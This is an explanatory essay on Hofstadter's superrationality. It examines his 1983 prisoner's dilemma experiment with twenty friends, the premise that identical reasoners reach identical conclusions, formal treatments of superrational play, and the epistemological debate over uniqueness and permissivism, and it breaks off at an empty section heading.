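# Superrationality and the assumption that identical reasoners reach identical conclusions

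## What is superrationality, and what does the argument for it assume?

Superrationality is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced it in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). A superrational player assumes that the other players reason as well as she does and will therefore reach the same conclusion, so she chooses the move that would give her the best result if everyone made it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that move is to cooperate, whereas the rational move in standard game theory is to defect.

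The argument for cooperating is short, but philosophers still disagree about it. Nearly all of it depends on the sameness premise, the claim that rational players in the same situation make the same choice. Hofstadter thought this was about as obvious as arithmetic, but it seems much less obvious what kind of claim it is. It could be a truth about logic, or only a decent guess about people, which would support a good deal less.

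### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, preferred a story about trade. You and a dealer arrange a secret swap. Each of you will leave a bag in the forest and pick up the other's, and you will never deal with each other again. To leave a full bag is to cooperate, and to leave an empty one is to defect. His standard payoffs are these, with yours first in each pair:

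| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The case for defecting takes two lines:

- If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.
- If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

Defecting pays more whether the other player cooperates or defects. Under the principle of dominance, a player should choose a move that pays more whatever the others do, so a player should defect. Hofstadter calls the four payoffs the temptation (5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). With any four numbers in that descending order, defecting still pays more in both cases.

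The prisoner's dilemma is also symmetric, meaning that every player faces the same choices and payoffs. So the other player can reason the same way, and you both end up with 1 when you could both have had 3. The dominance argument assumes much less than the argument for superrationality does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player only has to know her own payoffs. She doesn't need to know whether the other player is rational or what his payoffs are.

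### A letter to twenty friends

The standard analysis bothered Hofstadter enough that he wrote to twenty friends and invited them to play the game for real money, paid by *Scientific American*. Each friend had to phone him the same day with one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, and a short reason. That letter counted as the friend's move against each of the other nineteen. He asked them to consult nobody and to make as much money for themselves as they could, without caring whether they beat the others and without hoping to share the winnings afterwards.

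If all twenty cooperate, each collects 19 × $3 = $57. If all twenty defect, each collects 19 × $1 = $19. Defection still dominates, as it does with two players. Suppose that *k* of your nineteen opponents cooperate. Then C earns you 3*k* dollars. D earns you 5*k* from the cooperators plus 1 from each of the 19 − *k* defectors, or 4*k* + 19 in total. So D earns you *k* + 19 dollars more than C, whatever *k* is. A lone defector would collect $95, and everyone else would get $54.

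Hofstadter expected a majority of C's. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. The defectors beat the cooperators, as they had to, but they fell $14 short of what they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. (A defector needs at least ten cooperators among the others to clear $57.)

Several of the defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the game to a pair of buttons, one of which always pays more. Dorothy Denning said much the same in a sentence. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep over the choice. He wanted to cooperate, but his move would not affect anyone else's, so he felt he might as well treat the others' moves as fixed, which made D the best choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose work showed how well cooperative strategies do when the same players meet repeatedly, saw no reason to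 cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner, the writer on mathematical puzzles, called it a "horrible dilemma", compared it to Newcomb's paradox (a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice), and reluctantly defected.

The cooperators are a bigger problem for Hofstadter's theory than the defectors. Chris Morgan flipped a coin, which gave him C. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to list him as a defector. Hofstadter admits that these C's came "for the wrong reasons", and none of the reasons he records from cooperators involves superrationality, so the six C's are no evidence that anyone found the argument unaided.

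Scott Buresh came closest to superrational reasoning, but he defected. He assumed that the others were going through the same mental process as he was. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. Then he worked out his best reply to that many cooperators, which was to defect. Hofstadter comments that this calculation favours defection for any number of cooperators. Buresh had used his own mind as a model of the others' minds until this last step, but he didn't consider that they could work out a best reply too.

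Hofstadter's letter told the friends that they were all about equally bright, but not that everyone would decide by reasoning alone. He came to wish that it had, and in the column he asks his readers to imagine an extra paragraph telling the players that they are all very rational, that they should set aside guilt and morality and reason about each other's reasoning, and that everyone is getting the same instructions. Because the twenty friends never saw that paragraph, their answers are decent evidence about what clever people do with a strange letter, but very weak evidence about ideal reasoners.

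### The argument from arithmetic

Hofstadter thinks rational players are like two schoolchildren in different states who each divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither has influenced the other, because arithmetic is the same in both places. Likewise, if reasoning settles what to do in the game, it settles it for every rational player. He insists that "a valid argument must be universally compelling". It follows that either all rational players choose C or all of them choose D, which he calls the crux. A player then only has to ask whether she would rather have the $57 she gets if everyone chooses C or the $19 she gets if everyone chooses D, and she cooperates.

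Hofstadter argued that "If I choose C, everyone will choose C" is true but badly worded. He recognized that it sounds like a belief in telepathy or voodoo, and he blamed the word "choose". Schoolchildren work out the answer to 507 ÷ 13 rather than choosing it. He would rather have the player think that if reasoning leads her to C, it will lead everyone to C, since as a reasoner she is no different from the rest.

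Hofstadter supports this with the example of a pile of sealed envelopes, each holding someone's answer to the division. Suppose you have written 49, then notice your mistake and change it to 39. You now have a different belief about what the other envelopes contain, though the numbers inside them haven't changed. He says the same applies to C and D, even when the other players' moves are already on the table. You can't change their moves, but you can infer something about them from your own reasoning.

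This rebuts the charge of magic, but it is a weaker reply to Nagel, who did not make that charge. Nagel argued that his move had no effect on the others' moves. Hofstadter fully agrees, but they disagree about what one should do given that fact. The usual reply to arguments of this type is that one's own move has no causal influence on the other player's, so one should defect. Such arguments predate 1983, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a sympathetic treatment by Davis from 1977.

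The comparison with arithmetic also leaves out a circularity in the player's reasoning. The schoolgirl can predict the schoolboy's answer, but she doesn't use that prediction to do the division. A player in the game reasons partly from the fact that the answers will match, and Hofstadter calls seeing that fact the critical step towards the correct answer. He accepts that this is circular, and describes the solution as "a benign circle of logic". He also says that a player's confidence in a match should grow with her confidence in her own move, whether that move is C or D.

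Hofstadter uses a story to argue against the temptation to defect. You and your friend Jane have nearly identical taste in music, and two concerts fall on the same evening. You can't miss concert A, so you wish that Jane would go to concert B and tell you about it. But the more her taste resembles yours, the more her report would be worth to you, and the surer you can be that she will go to A as well. Hofstadter concludes that choosing D undermines your reasons for choosing it, because you hoped to profit from a cooperator, and a cooperator would have to be someone who thinks differently from you. This counters the reasoning of a player who defects in the hope of getting the $5. It doesn't counter the reasoning of a player who defects purely because defection is dominant, since she never assumed that the other player would cooperate, and her argument also covers the case where he defects.

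Hofstadter adds that it isn't quite enough for the players to be rational. Each must also be able to count on the others being rational, and on their counting on everyone to be rational, and so on without end. He calls such reasoners superrational, and defines them recursively as thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. He compares this to physics, where an electron's behaviour depends on photons whose behaviour in turn depends on electrons, and the whole regress is resolved at once. The players can also cut their regress short once they all see that their situation is symmetric. The argument gives a player no reason to cooperate with someone outside such a group, such as a convinced believer in dominance.

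### Two kinds of similarity

Hofstadter conflates two ideas of similarity, and only one of them supports his conclusion. The first is statistical. When about a third of the answers had come in, they stood at five D's to two C's. He asks whether one could have extrapolated from these to the final result of 14–6, and one could have. He explains this by the same principle that television networks use to project an election from a few early towns. People in the same situation feel much the same mixture of pressures, in different strengths, so you can predict roughly how a large group will divide from a small sample.

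The second idea is logical. The two schoolchildren agree because there is one right answer and both can calculate it, so we don't need a sample to know that they will.

Statistical similarity comes in degrees, applies to bad reasoners as well as good ones, and is compatible with disagreement. Here it predicted a 14–6 split, an outcome that logical similarity is meant to exclude. The phone calls supported statistical similarity, but the argument needs logical similarity. Hofstadter relies on statistical similarity again in his September 1983 column, where he tells readers that "to sample yourself is to sample the field". A player who takes that advice arrives at a matching probability, her estimate of how likely the other player is to make the same choice as she does. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether a high matching probability is a reason to cooperate.

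### The argument in steps

With the stories and the election returns taken out, the argument looks like this:

1. Reason dictates an answer. Valid reasoning singles out one move in this game.
2. It dictates the same answer to every rational player.
3. All the players know this, know that all of them know it, and so on.
4. So only two outcomes remain, the one where everyone cooperates and the one where everyone defects.
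5. Each player earns more in the first, so each rational player cooperates.

Steps 1 and 2 together give the sameness premise. Hofstadter argues for step 2 at length but mostly takes step 1 for granted, even though his friend Bob Wolf, a logician, denied it outright and called the game a paradox with no rational solution.

Steps 4 and 5 are the part that mathematicians have found easiest to write down. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, call a move *a\** superrationally justifiable if, for every player *i* and every available move *a*,

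$$\pi_i(a^*, \ldots, a^*) \geq \pi_i(a, \ldots, a),$$

where π<sub>i</sub> is player *i*'s payoff. In words, *a\** is the best move for each player on the assumption that everyone makes the same one. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that move is C. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, gives an equivalent definition for symmetric games and names the result a Hofstadter equilibrium. It differs from the standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing her move alone. In the prisoner's dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

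Tohmé and Viglizzo prove that in a symmetric game all players earn the same amount whenever they all make the same move, so they agree on which of the matching outcomes is best. With finitely many moves, there is always at least one best matching outcome, though there are sometimes several, and in some games players do better by randomising. Without symmetry, players may disagree about which matching outcome is best. Suppose two people each choose between a boxing match and the ballet. If both go to the boxing, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the ballet, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they go to different places, they get nothing. Each prefers a different matching outcome, so neither has a superrational move.

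These definitions select a move from the payoff table, but they don't explain why a player would consider only matching outcomes. Tohmé and Viglizzo acknowledge this and have to bring in the players' beliefs separately. According to Fourny, a player following the Nash approach holds the other player's move fixed while she varies her own, whereas a superrational player supposes that if she had moved differently, he would have too. This is a substantial assumption, and it has to come from steps 1 to 3.

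Step 5 is also doubtful. A believer in dominance can accept the first four steps without changing her mind, because two players who both reason by dominance also make the same move. Hofstadter describes this at the start of his column, where two players who reason alike both defect and collect a dollar each. So the fact that both players make the same move doesn't by itself favour C. The player comes to prefer C only by comparing the two remaining outcomes as if both were still open to her, although by step 1 reason has already ruled one of them out.

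### What "know" and "dictate" mean

Two ordinary words in the list have exact counterparts in logic. The knowledge in step 3 is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class whose instructor is running late. Every student may know this privately and still think she is the only one who does. Once a student says it aloud, each student knows that the others know, and knows that the others know that she knows. Hofstadter's missing paragraph was an attempt at such an announcement. It ends with the statement that everyone is being told the same thing, "including this".

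"Dictates" is harder. One way to make it exact is to replace reason in general with a formal system, which is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be a mechanical way to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is then a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The standard system for the natural numbers, Peano arithmetic, writes 1 as 0′ and 2 as 0″, where the mark ′ means "the next number after". Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. Here is a proof in it that 1 + 1 = 2:

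- 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, by the second axiom.
- 0′ + 0 = 0′, by the first axiom.
- So 0′ + 0′ = 0″.

Any person or machine that checks these lines will get the same result, so this is about as close as any argument comes to compelling everyone.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic also has an axiom that 0 does not come after any number. If we add the axiom 1 + 1 = 0, the proof above gives 0″ = 0, which contradicts that axiom, so the system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement it can express. If it could express claims about games, it would prove both that a rational player cooperates and that she defects.

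Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a system is sound only if everything it proves is true. A system whose only axiom is 13 × 49 = 507 is consistent, since nothing in it contradicts the axiom, but it is unsound, since 13 × 49 is 637. Twenty people who used this system to divide 507 by 13 would all write down 49, and each could correctly predict the others' answers.

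## Must identical reasoners reach the same conclusion?

Twenty people who trust the same false axiom will all write down 49, so people can give matching answers without reasoning well. They do have to be identical in some respect, though, and "identical" could mean at least four things:

- They are exact copies, which run the same deterministic procedure on the same input. (A procedure is deterministic if the input settles the output.)
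- They follow equivalent procedures, which work differently but always turn the same input into the same output.
- They have shared standards. They are different people who accept the same rules of good reasoning.
- They are merely alike, with similar intelligence, background and habits of mind.

The sameness premise is trivially true for exact copies. Two calculators of the same model give the same answer to 507 ÷ 13, and if a design fault makes one show 49 instead of 39, the other does too. You don't need a theory of rationality to predict this, and the same is true of two copies of a program that always defects.

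When two reasoners use different but equivalent procedures, someone has to prove that the procedures are equivalent. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, give the example of two people who both add perfectly in their heads but use different methods. One might carry digits from right to left while the other rounds up and then subtracts. School algebra shows that the two methods agree for all numbers. But no general method exists for determining whether two arbitrary computer programs always produce the same output.

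Shared standards guarantee the same conclusion only if they determine the answer and everyone applies them correctly. Two pupils who accept the same rules of division can still write 39 and 49 for the same problem if one makes a mistake. People who are similar but not identical can easily disagree. When Hofstadter wrote to a married couple, Dorothy and Peter Denning, she defected and he cooperated, the reverse of what Hofstadter had predicted.

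Hofstadter told the players in his letter that they were all about equally bright, and the paragraph he wished he had added would have given them something closer to shared standards. Both would make the players similar, but not identical. Yet he jumps from similar reasoning to identical conclusions when he claims that ideal thinkers "undergoing similar throes of reasoning agony" will necessarily come up with the identical answer. Tohmé and Viglizzo quote the sentence with "the same" in place of "similar", which makes the claim much easier to believe.

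### What can separate exact copies

Even exact copies can make different moves if their inputs differ. Suppose a program cooperates if the player's surname begins with A through M and otherwise defects. A copy given the name Brenner will cooperate, while a copy given the name Policansky will defect. The example is contrived, but any letter addressed to its reader by name gives each reader a slightly different input. Before you can rely on a copy of yourself to make the same move, you have to know that your shared procedure ignores every difference between what you saw and what the copy saw.

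One difference deserves special attention, namely knowing which copy you are. The payoffs of a symmetric game give a player no way to tell her seat from anyone else's. If somebody tells her that she is Player 1, however, she has an extra input, and sometimes she can use it. Tohmé and Viglizzo describe a symmetric game in which matching is the worst outcome:

| | Other plays *a* | Other plays *b* |
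|---|---|---|
| **You play *a*** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **You play *b*** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor face a similar game. If they always step to the same side, they never get past each other. Superrationality can justify either move, since both give the same payoff if everyone makes them, but that payoff is 0. In both pure-strategy Nash equilibria, the players make different moves. Now suppose the copies know their player numbers and both follow the rule "Player 1 plays *a* and Player 2 plays *b*". Their identical reasoning then leads them to make different moves, and each gets a payoff of 1.

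Copies can also make different moves by randomising. A mixed strategy is a rule that gives each move a probability, such as "toss a coin and play *a* on heads". Copies who follow it play *a* with the same probability, but their coins may land differently. If both play *a* with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. Each then gets ½ on average, which is more than the 0 they get if they always match but less than the 1 they could get by using their numbers.

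This works only if the coins are independent. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. Two copies with the same seed would get the same sequence and collide every time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, randomising gains the players nothing. Hofstadter supposes that both players cooperate with the same probability *p*. Each player's average is then

$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2.$$

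This rises steadily from 1 when *p* is 0 to 3 when *p* is 1, so players who share the same *p* do best by always cooperating. If both players followed Chris Morgan and tossed a coin, they would average 2.25.

### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter also invented a game in which superrational players have to randomise. S. N. Platonia, an imaginary oil trillionaire, writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram within 48 hours. If two or more reply, nobody gets anything. They don't know who the others are and may not try to find out, and the winner must promise not to share.

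If all twenty reach the same definite decision, either twenty telegrams arrive or none does, and nobody wins. So suppose that each player rolls a die and sends a telegram with probability *p*. The probability that exactly one telegram arrives is

$$20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}.$$

If each of the twenty players sends with probability *p*, the probability that exactly one sends is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *p* = 19*p*, so the best value is *p* = 1/20. With *n* players it is 1/*n*.

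At *p* = 1/20, exactly one telegram arrives about 38% of the time, none about 36% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. Each player has just under a 2% chance of winning the billion, worth about $19 million on average. As the number of players grows, the chance of exactly one telegram falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37%.

Many people told Hofstadter that a player who should stay out according to her roll has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. He replied that she never really decided to abide by the die if she ignores an unfavorable roll. For players who doubt their willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and, depending on the result, irrevocably sends the telegram or doesn't.

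The button would work, but without it the objection is better than Hofstadter allows. Suppose you have rolled badly, and you ask what everyone with a bad roll should now do. If they all stay out, your chance of winning is zero. If they all roll again and send with probability *q*, your chance is

$$q\,\bigl(0.95\,(1-q)\bigr)^{19},$$

since each of the others stays out only if both of her rolls are bad. This is highest at *q* = 1/20. So the reasoning that told you to roll once now tells you to roll again. If you reconsider after every bad roll, you will sooner or later send a telegram, and so will everyone else. Hofstadter says that a superrational player would have no trouble holding back. But for that she needs more than the belief that others reason as she does. She also has to settle on a policy before she rolls and refuse to reopen the question.

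### Believing that the others are the same

Real players don't know that they are copies of each other, so Tohmé and Viglizzo ask what they would have to believe. They use the notion of a type, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. A player's type sums up her information and beliefs, including her beliefs about the other players' types. A player has a superrational type *t* if she is certain of two things:

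- Every other player is also of type *t*.
- Every other player will make the same superrationally justifiable move *a*.

The definition of *t* refers to *t*, and this loop replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

A player with these beliefs can still defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player of superrational type is certain that the other will cooperate, so she could defect and collect 5. Tohmé and Viglizzo accept this and add a rule, which they call a superrational strategy, that a player of superrational type makes the move she is certain the others will make. They then prove that if a game has exactly one superrationally justifiable move, and every player has a superrational type and follows a superrational strategy, everyone makes that move.

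The proof takes one sentence because the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. Tohmé and Viglizzo point out that the usual conditions for reaching a Nash equilibrium are demanding too, since they require players to know each other's moves. That's fair, but a player in a Nash equilibrium makes the move with the highest payoff given what she expects the others to do. A superrational player in the prisoner's dilemma gives up 2 points, by her own estimate, to match the other player. The theorem describes consistent superrational play precisely, but it gives a rational player no reason to adopt the matching rule.

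The theorem also fails if two moves tie for best. In an example from Tohmé and Viglizzo, two players each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They get 3 each if they both choose *a* or both choose *b*, 2 each if they both choose *c*, and nothing if their choices differ.

One player may be certain that they will both play *a*, and the other that they will both play *b*. Both players have superrational types and follow superrational strategies, yet they both get 0. Each is wrongly certain that the other is of her own type. If they toss coins to choose between *a* and *b*, they average only 1.5. They would get 2 by both playing *c*, the only move that stands out, but *c* isn't superrationally justifiable.

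Exact copies with the same input would make the same choice between *a* and *b*. If one breaks ties by taking the first move on the list, so does the other. People who share only their standards could easily break the tie differently, because those standards rank *a* and *b* equally.

Tohmé and Viglizzo also consider players who draw their types from different sets, so that no two types are the same. They pair types whose beliefs mirror each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this pairs two players who each expect the other to cooperate, but also two who each expect the other to defect. Mirrored beliefs are therefore compatible with both outcomes, and only a comparison of payoffs favours the cooperators.

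All of this applies to symmetric games, though *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric ones. In the choice between boxing and ballet, even having both players choose boxing with the same probability doesn't help, since one player does best if both are certain to go to the boxing and the other if both are certain to go to the ballet. Tohmé and Viglizzo rightly conclude that the game has no superrational solution, but the probabilities of boxing that they give as best for the two players, 1/3 and 2/3, are actually the worst.

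### Does the evidence allow only one rational opinion?

Hofstadter's players share standards at most, so to get the sameness premise he has to argue that good reasoners with the same information reach the same conclusion. Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief have long debated this. Richard Feldman introduced the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) towards any claim. Roger White defended a version of it in 2005. Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational opinion. In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023) put the number of papers on permissivism since White's at over 80.

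Probability theory offers a simple way to be a permissivist. Suppose that a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times in a row. If you started 50% confident that it was two-headed, you should now be 89% confident, but if you started at 10%, you should now be at 47%. Both calculations are correct and use the same three tosses. As Titelbaum and Kopec explain, subjective Bayesians accept many starting points as rational, whereas objective Bayesians accept only one.

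White's best argument against permissivism is that it would make weighing the evidence pointless. If your evidence permits you either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it, taking a pill that gives you one of the two beliefs at random would make you just as likely to be right as weighing the evidence.

White assumed that if rational methods can lead to opposite conclusions, they must do so about equally often. Titelbaum and Kopec reply by imagining a room of ten people who have the same evidence but use different methods of reasoning. Each time they consider a hypothesis, nine reach the true conclusion and one reaches the false one. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, but over time each person is wrong 10% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec argue that each person may rationally believe what her own method tells her, even though she knows that somebody in the room disagrees, because her method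 gives her a 90% chance of being right, while taking a pill that gave her a belief at random would give her a 50% chance.

This is a good reply to White, but it doesn't prove permissivism. A defender of uniqueness can insist that at most one of the ten methods is rational, however good the others' records are. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that they are only showing what follows if all ten are rational.

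The room example also provides an estimate of how well rational reasoners might predict each other. You have a 90% chance of being right, in which case eight of the other nine people agree with you. If you are wrong, nobody does. The chance that another person chosen at random agrees with you is therefore 0.9 × 8/9, or 80%, which is high but short of the 100% that the sameness premise requires.

Defenders of uniqueness also reply that the ten people don't have the same evidence, because each knows what her own reasoning concluded, and that is itself a piece of evidence. This may rescue the uniqueness thesis, but it doesn't help Hofstadter. If two players reached different answers, their evidence would therefore differ, and the thesis couldn't rule out their disagreement.

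Hofstadter can't rely on discussion to bring the players to the same conclusion either. In the room, if you ask one person at random and she disagrees with you, your confidence should drop from 90% to 50%. (In ten typical rounds, each of you is the odd one out once.) Permissivists can therefore explain how rational people converge once they discuss their conclusions. But Hofstadter's players can't talk to each other, so he needs them to agree in isolation. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that assuming rational reasoners will do this is practically the same as assuming uniqueness, so the assumption can't be used to argue for uniqueness.

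Hofstadter argues that if rational thinkers could reach different answers, reasoning would be subjective and its conclusions a matter of preference. Titelbaum and Kopec's example of climate science suggests that reasoning can be objective even when reasoners disagree. Research groups use different methods and often make different predictions, yet as far as anyone can check, each group is generally reliable. Their reasoning is objective in the sense that the climate, not their preferences, determines whether their predictions are right.

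The debate remains open. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield agree that rational beliefs are valuable mainly because they tend to be accurate, but they disagree about whether more than one answer can be rational. Horowitz and Dogramaci think that the question "how likely is it?" presupposes a single answer, since a weather forecaster who announced both a 40% and a 60% chance of showers would make no sense. Schoenfield argues that nobody expects one precise figure for the chance of rain in Honolulu exactly a hundred years from now to be more accurate than all the others. She also suspects that the two sides are partly just using the word "rational" differently. If she is right, Hofstadter could define "rational" so strictly that only one answer qualifies. The sameness premise would then be true by definition, but a player would need much stronger evidence that the others were rational in that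 sense.

*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* challenges permissivists to explain why some cases allow several opinions and others only one. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism*, by contrast, argues that not only may two people differ, but a single person can also have several rational options. This stronger form of permissivism would be worse for Hofstadter, since even two people with the same standards could then rationally disagree.

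Hofstadter needs uniqueness for choices as well as beliefs, but the epistemologists' thesis covers only beliefs. Two shoppers can agree about everything in the shop and still rationally choose different tins of the same soup, as in the tie between *a* and *b*. Hofstadter and the believers in dominance both think that one move in the prisoner's dilemma is better than the other, but they disagree about which.

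Most people on both sides can agree about deductive reasoning. According to Titelbaum and Kopec, any plausible form of permissivism requires all rational methods to reach the right answer when it follows logically from true evidence. A permissivist can therefore accept that every competent pupil gets 39. Hofstadter doesn't have to establish uniqueness if "a rational player cooperates" follows by deduction from the rules of the game and some agreed axioms about rational play. But if a player reaches that conclusion by weighing considerations, as a jury weighs evidence, he does.

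## Is "all rational players choose alike" an axiom about what can be proved?

If a player reaches her move by deduction, there must be something to deduce it from. Suppose there is a theory of play, a formal system in which anyone can derive what a rational player does in the game at hand. Call the theory T and the two players Ann and Bob, and write C(a) for "Ann plays C", D(b) for "Bob plays D", and so on. The sameness premise can now mean at least three things:

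- Equal moves: Ann plays C if and only if Bob plays C.
- Equal proofs: T proves C(a) if and only if T proves C(b).
- Obedience: if T proves that a player makes a certain move, she makes it.

You could check equal moves by opening the two players' envelopes, without knowing any logic. Equal proofs is a claim about a formal system, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone plays the game. Obedience connects the formal system to the players.

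Hofstadter doesn't separate the claim that the same things can be proved about every player from the claim that every player makes the same move. His remark that "whatever reason dictates to one, it will dictate to all" is about proofs, but his conclusion that the letters will be all C's or all D's is about moves. The first claim needs no axiom, because anyone can prove it about a theory that treats the players alike, but the second doesn't follow from it.

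### Swapping the names

In a small theory of play for the prisoner's dilemma, the axioms are that each player plays C or D, that neither plays both, and that the payoffs are as in the table. One payoff axiom is "If Ann plays C and Bob plays D, then Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 5". Swapping the names gives "If Bob plays C and Ann plays D, then Bob gets 0 and Ann gets 5", which is also an axiom. The same is true of every other axiom, so swapping the names leaves the set of axioms unchanged.

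Any theory like this satisfies equal proofs: C(a) is provable exactly when C(b) is. Suppose we swap the names a and b in every line of a proof of C(a). If a line was an axiom, the swapped line is an axiom too. If it followed from earlier lines by a rule, the swapped line follows from the swapped earlier lines by the same rule, because rules of inference depend only on the form of sentences. For example, "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q", whoever P and Q are about. The swapped list is therefore a proof of C(b). The same swap turns any proof of C(b) into a proof of C(a).

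To see this at work, add two crude axioms, that Ann doesn't play C and that Bob doesn't play C:

| Proof about Ann | The same proof with the names swapped |
|---|---|
| C(a) or D(a), by an axiom | C(b) or D(b), by an axiom |
| Not C(a), by an axiom | Not C(b), by an axiom |
| So D(a) | So D(b) |

The argument uses no facts about rationality or about how similar Ann and Bob are. If T also contains Peano arithmetic, it can express statements about its own proofs. T can then prove that swapping Ann's and Bob's names in a statement doesn't change whether T proves it, because swapping two names throughout a proof is a mechanical operation.

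The argument works only if the axioms treat the players alike. It fails if T has an axiom about Ann alone, such as "Player 1 is Ann". It also fails for the choice between boxing and ballet, where Ann is the player who prefers boxing. "If both go to the boxing, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1" is an axiom there, but swapping the names makes it false.

That game has a subtler symmetry. Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines a symmetry of a game as any relabelling of the moves, and possibly the players, that preserves the payoffs. If you swap Ann with Bob and also boxing with ballet, the payoff table stays the same. So if T's other axioms don't single out a player or an evening by name, T proves that Ann goes to the boxing if and only if it proves that Bob goes to the ballet. If such a theory settled where each player goes, they would go to different places and get nothing. It is therefore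 best for an even-handed theory to leave their choices open or let them randomise, although Hofstadter's schoolchildren make it look harmless for one theory to determine everyone's choice. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries, possibly a randomised one. In this game, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3 and gets 2/3 on average.

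### Equal proofs without equal moves

A model of a theory is a way of settling the facts that makes all its axioms true. Anything a theory proves is true in all its models, so if a sentence is false in even one model, the theory doesn't prove it.

Without the two crude axioms, the small theory has four models, one for each outcome of the game. In one, Ann plays C and Bob plays D, so the theory doesn't prove equal moves. Yet equal proofs holds, because the theory proves neither C(a) nor C(b). The symmetry of the axioms ensures that the model in which only Ann cooperates is matched by one in which only Bob does, but it doesn't make either model symmetric.

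Artemov (2013), in *On definitive solutions of strategic games*, recommends that theorists reason directly from the rules of the game and use particular models only to check that the rules are consistent or to show that something doesn't follow from them. Otherwise, he warns, a theorist may mistake a peculiarity of one model for a consequence of the rules. Someone who modeled the prisoner's dilemma with two matching players and inferred that the rules require equal moves would be making that mistake.

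Equal moves can still be true, and we can add it to the theory as an axiom. This removes the two models where only one player cooperates and leaves those where both cooperate or both defect. The enlarged theory proves that Ann and Bob make the same move, but still doesn't prove which one. It also satisfies equal proofs, since C(b) follows from C(a) and the new axiom. But a theory can satisfy equal proofs without proving equal moves.

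Knowing exactly the same things doesn't help Ann and Bob either. Bacharach and Mongin (1994), in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, describe a model of players who know all the logical consequences of what they start with ("cleverness") and nothing else ("cloisteredness"). If two such players start with the small theory, each knows that the other will play C or D. Neither can deduce anything more about the other or about herself, and one may cooperate while the other defects.

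### From proofs to moves

Two further assumptions close the gap. Suppose that swapping the names leaves T's axioms unchanged, and that T is also decisive and sound. Then:

1. T proves C(a) or T proves D(a), because it is decisive.
2. If it proves C(a), it also proves C(b), by swapping the names.
3. In that case Ann and Bob both play C, because whatever T proves is true.
4. If T proves D(a) instead, both play D, by the same steps.

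T only has to decide Ann's move, because swapping the players in the proof decides Bob's. And T has to be sound only about the players' moves, which amounts to the players obeying T. Whether we call this soundness or obedience mainly affects whether we fault the theory or the player when it fails. If T proves that Ann defects and she cooperates, a critic will say that T is unsound and a defender of T will say that Ann is irrational, but step 3 fails either way. For example, a theory built on dominance proves that both Dennings defect, but Peter Denning cooperated.

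Hofstadter's text contains both assumptions. Decisiveness is the clause "if reasoning dictates an answer", and obedience comes from his stipulation that reasoning alone guides the players. He argues at length that logic is universal, but that provides only step 2.

Decisiveness is a strong assumption. It fails when two moves tie for best, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* excludes games with ties because they could have several equilibria, which would contradict the premise of the reasoning. Even in some games without ties, there may be no theory of play that can give an answer. And even if T is sound, Ann, who reasons in T, can't necessarily rely on its soundness, because Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove its own soundness.

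So the sameness premise is not an axiom about what can be proved. Its claim about proofs is a small theorem about symmetric theories, but getting equal moves requires either assuming that T is decisive and sound or stipulating them outright.

### Transparency of reason

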